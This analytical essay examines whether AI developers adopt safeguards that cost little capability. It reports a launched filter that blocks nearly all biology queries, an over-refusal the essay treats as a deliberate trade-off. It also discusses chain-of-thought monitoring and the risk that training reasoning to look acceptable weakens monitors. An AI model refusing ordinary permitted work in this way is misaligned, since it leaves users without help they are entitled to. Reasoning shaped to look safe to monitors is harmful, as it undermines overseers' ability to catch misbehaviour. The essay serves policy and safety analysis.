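Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that it knew would block almost all biology queries, because it judged that delaying the launch to refine the filter would be worse for users. This conflicts with a simple version of the rule, which would predict that so much over-refusal keeps a filter out of the product. But if launching without any filter was never an option, the decision fits the rule, because Anthropic chose the safe course that it thought was better for users. A company also earns more by launching sooner, so Anthropic's commercial interest favored the same choice, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

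OpenAI's decision to expand monitoring and pause some training fits this pattern less well. The Next Web attributes the decision to the July breach at Hugging Face and the August tests suggesting that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Both events made monitoring look more beneficial without reducing its cost. OpenAI took on the expense when it did not expect a profit until at least 2030. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

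In an earlier case, OpenAI adopted a safeguard that also had a commercial use. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company designed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to hide the chain of thought from users. The main reason he gives is that if users could read the reasoning, OpenAI might come under pressure to train it to look acceptable, which would make it less useful for monitoring. A secondary reason was to stop other developers from training their models on it. Outsiders cannot check which reason mattered more, because both would have led to the same design.

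For the rule to explain any of these decisions, the developer must have had some idea of the cost before deciding.

| Decision | Did a measured cost come first? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek keeps the language reward in DeepSeek-R1 | Not the published one, since the smaller model in that experiment had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Earlier tests are possible. |
| Anthropic redesigns its first classifier system | Yes. It had published the overhead and refusal rate in 2025. |
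| Anthropic launches Fable 5 with a broad filter | Partly. It knew the filter blocked nearly all biology queries, but has not published an estimate of what users would lose. |
| OpenAI expands its monitoring | Unclear. It announced the 20 per cent estimate together with the expansion. |
| OpenAI hides the chain of thought | Pachocki mentions no measurement. |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | It chose a minimum length of six weeks. The forecast of the effect on AI progress came a day later, from outsiders. |

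Only the classifier redesign clearly followed from a measured cost, which led Anthropic to improve the safeguard rather than abandon it.

These cases can't settle whether the rule is true, because almost all of them are decisions to adopt something. A safeguard that a laboratory tried and abandoned because of its cost may never appear in a paper or an announcement, so even a strong effect of cost on adoption could go unnoticed. A fair test would require listing proposed safeguards, estimating the cost and benefit of each before any laboratory had decided, and then recording which ones laboratories adopted.

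### Incentives to report small or large costs

The belief that laboratories adopt safeguards with a small capability loss gives anyone promoting a safeguard, including researchers outside the big companies, a reason to report a small loss. Tice and colleagues, most of whom work at a small research group or at universities, describe the loss from their technique as "minimal" and put it at no more than 4 points. That figure comes from subtracting rounded averages, but the individual test scores in their paper give a loss of about 4.6 points when the documents appear throughout training.

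Some losses were larger than the average. Scores fell from 85 to 74 per cent on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66 to 55 per cent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 50. Tice and colleagues describe MMLU scores as largely consistent, but the scores fell by 6 points in both late versions of the technique. They point out that the original training text had been heavily tuned for several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might lower the scores. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too many for them to repeat any with a different seed. They disclose all of this, so readers have the information to dispute the word "minimal".

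Choosing among results can make a cost look small even if every result is honest. Suppose a safeguard lowers performance by 2 points on each of five tests, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.3 points. The lowest of the five measured losses will be about

2 − 1.16 × 1.3 ≈ 0.5 points

on average, and the highest about 3.5. A company that publishes only its favourite test could therefore report almost any cost in that range without inventing anything. The choice of baseline gives it similar freedom, as with the 40-fold saving in computing power that Anthropic reported for its classifiers, which would have been less than 30-fold against the older system.

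A company may also want its sacrifices for safety to look large. By giving up something valuable, it can show that it takes the risk seriously, because a less committed company would not do the same. OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead and Anthropic's six-week delay can both serve this purpose. A large figure also helps a company argue that its rivals should have to bear the same burden. But a sacrifice is convincing only if outsiders can check its size, and they cannot check OpenAI's figure because the company has not disclosed how much of its computing power is monitored.

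Despite these incentives, companies' own figures are worth using because there are often no others. Only the developer has the traffic of a live product, the version of a frontier model from before its safety training, or the records of a large RL run. Outside researchers would have to use small open models, which are often a misleading guide to large ones.

Company figures are more credible when they go against the company's interest. DeepSeek had little to gain from reporting that its reward lowered coding scores, and Anthropic had even less to gain from admitting that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Figures are also more useful when the company publishes the counts and baselines behind them, which lets others calculate a less flattering number. Cunningham and colleagues published these for their classifiers, but OpenAI did not publish them for its monitoring.

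### What researchers ask developers to disclose

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known request for developers to take monitorability into account. It asks them to develop good evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. The paper's 41 authors include Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it gives their personal views and does not commit these companies to anything.

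They give examples of such decisions. A developer might weigh whether to use an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought, and explain its decision in the system card if it deploys the model. If monitorability declines during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model). But if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might reasonably accept the loss.

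A developer choosing between checkpoints could estimate the capability loss with unusually little extra work, because both versions already exist. Suppose the latest checkpoint scores 71 per cent on a capability test and 0.60 for monitorability, while an earlier one scores 68 per cent and 0.70. A developer that chooses the earlier one gives up 3 percentage points of capability for 0.10 of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues ask only that developers publish the monitorability results. If system cards gave both pairs of scores, outsiders could also see how much capability a company had been willing to give up.

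Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider the whole risk, including how well the monitor works and how likely the model is to misbehave. They don't propose a minimum monitorability score or a fixed rate for trading monitorability against capability. They also warn that firmly committing to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could rule out better safety methods, since some kinds of supervision might greatly improve alignment. But this flexibility lets a company justify nearly any choice afterwards. A published score would at least show what the company knew when it chose.

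If users could see the chain of thought, they could report problems, but the developer might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look safe. The paper therefore makes no recommendation about showing it to users, and OpenAI hid its model's reasoning because of the same concern.

Davies and Bearman ask developers to give outside researchers access to chains of thought and to report four indicators. Naturalness and faithfulness describe the quality of the reasoning, while detection and uplift describe how effective monitoring is. They audited the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that no company reported all four, though each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer.

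This makes it hard for a company to claim that any one indicator is impossible to report. It doesn't show that reporting all four would be easy, since each company may have published only the ones its existing tools could measure. Companies might also have left out their worst results. An audit of published documents can't distinguish these explanations. If one company reports faithfulness and another reports detection, readers can't compare the two companies. None of the four indicators measures how much capability a model loses by being monitorable, so even full disclosure would have to be combined with other figures to test the rule about safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

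### The competition argument

Disclosure would help outsiders judge a company's choices, but a company might still leave out a worthwhile safeguard for fear of losing customers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives encourage a "race to the bottom". By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives increasingly thought they could not safely slow the race by themselves.

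Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard that brings a company 3 units of benefit and costs 1 unit to run. If only one adopts it, customers worth 4 units move to the other. The table shows what company A gains or loses.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 2 | −2 |
| A does not adopt | 4 | 0 |

Laboratory A is better off without the safeguard whatever laboratory B does, and the same is true for B. Neither adopts it, although both would prefer that both did. A promise doesn't help, because each gains by breaking it. But if the customers who switch are worth only 1 unit, A should adopt the safeguard whatever B does. If B adopts it, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by not adopting. If B doesn't, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. The competition argument therefore depends on how many customers would leave because of the safeguard.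 If a reliable measurement showed that users would barely notice the safeguard, that could remove the problem without any new rule.

Companies also behaved better in 2026 than the most pessimistic version of the argument predicts. According to The Next Web, OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to carry on. OpenAI slowed down even though its closest rival had said it would not. In November, Anthropic postponed a training run although no law required it to. Both interruptions were fairly short, and both companies continued to release models. These cases show that companies will accept some disadvantage alone, but we don't know whether they would accept one large enough to lose them the lead.

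Amodei thinks reputation can push companies in the other direction, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his second essay, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would raise R, the reputational benefit, for every competitor. The evidence is his own recollection, and he does not name the practices that spread this way. He also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, but that a company speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

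### Proposals for shared rules

Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are "shared safety bars". Some companies already have policies that tie further development to safety conditions, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Pachocki doubts that voluntary restraint will be enough, and wants these policies to develop into widely mandated conditions that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. His essay did not announce an immediate slowdown at OpenAI (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

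A mandatory safety standard would change how a company evaluates a safeguard. Without one, the company compares a monitored training run with an unmonitored one, and monitoring looks like a loss. If the standard made unmonitored runs illegal, the company would compare the monitored run with no run at all. Pachocki already expects confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. If he is right, better monitoring would let a company train stronger models sooner, and that gain would make up for the work spent on monitoring.

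Pachocki also says the best reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI built by others. A bar that held back only the companies willing to obey it could weaken those defences, so who has to comply matters as much as how high the bar is.

On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, offers a starting point for shared safety standards and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) summarise the plan as requiring laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

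Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. The speed limit would include the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and argued that only a law could make every company comply. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether.

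In the two-company example, a company gains 2 units by leaving out the safeguard when the other adopts it. A law that imposes a larger penalty for leaving it out makes adoption the better choice for both, without having to compensate them for the safeguard. But the regulator has to be able to tell whether a company has complied, which is presumably why Amodei's plan includes both auditors and embedded evaluators.

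David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the rules would impose fixed costs that a big laboratory with a single family of models can afford, but that are impractical for the many small custom models businesses now use.

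Whether Sacks is right depends on the kind of cost. His point is strong for fixed costs. If audits and risk assessments cost 20 million dollars a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning 40 billion dollars, and half the revenue of a company earning 40 million. But a monitoring overhead of 20 per cent of monitored inference grows with use, so it takes about the same share from a large company as from a small one, apart from the cost of building the monitor. A waiting period could hurt the leader most. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and if a law used the same wording, companies further behind could keep working while the leader waited.

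Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by exempting small developers, but this would reduce safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards are left. Basing the exemption on a model's capabilities instead of the company's size would address part of this worry, but someone would have to pay to test the model.

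Sacks had proposed an alternative in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the laboratories they could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability to government approval. Liability raises B in the earlier inequality, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has more reason to prevent it. It also lets the company choose the cheapest safeguard that works. It gives much weaker protection against harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, or harm too great for the company to pay for. Sacks seems to consider such disasters unlikely. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about the size of the risk, which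 measuring the cost of safeguards cannot settle.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies for a different reason. He agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and wants regulation, but he questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A rule that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader more than its rivals. This is a reason for people outside the companies to write the rules and check the reported costs. The same concern applies to Sacks's suggestion that the laboratories slow down by themselves.

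National rules would also leave the same problem between countries. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei also wants cooperation with China on safety, but he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and puts less weight on an agreement. Neither approach has produced binding rules so far. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but according to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December.
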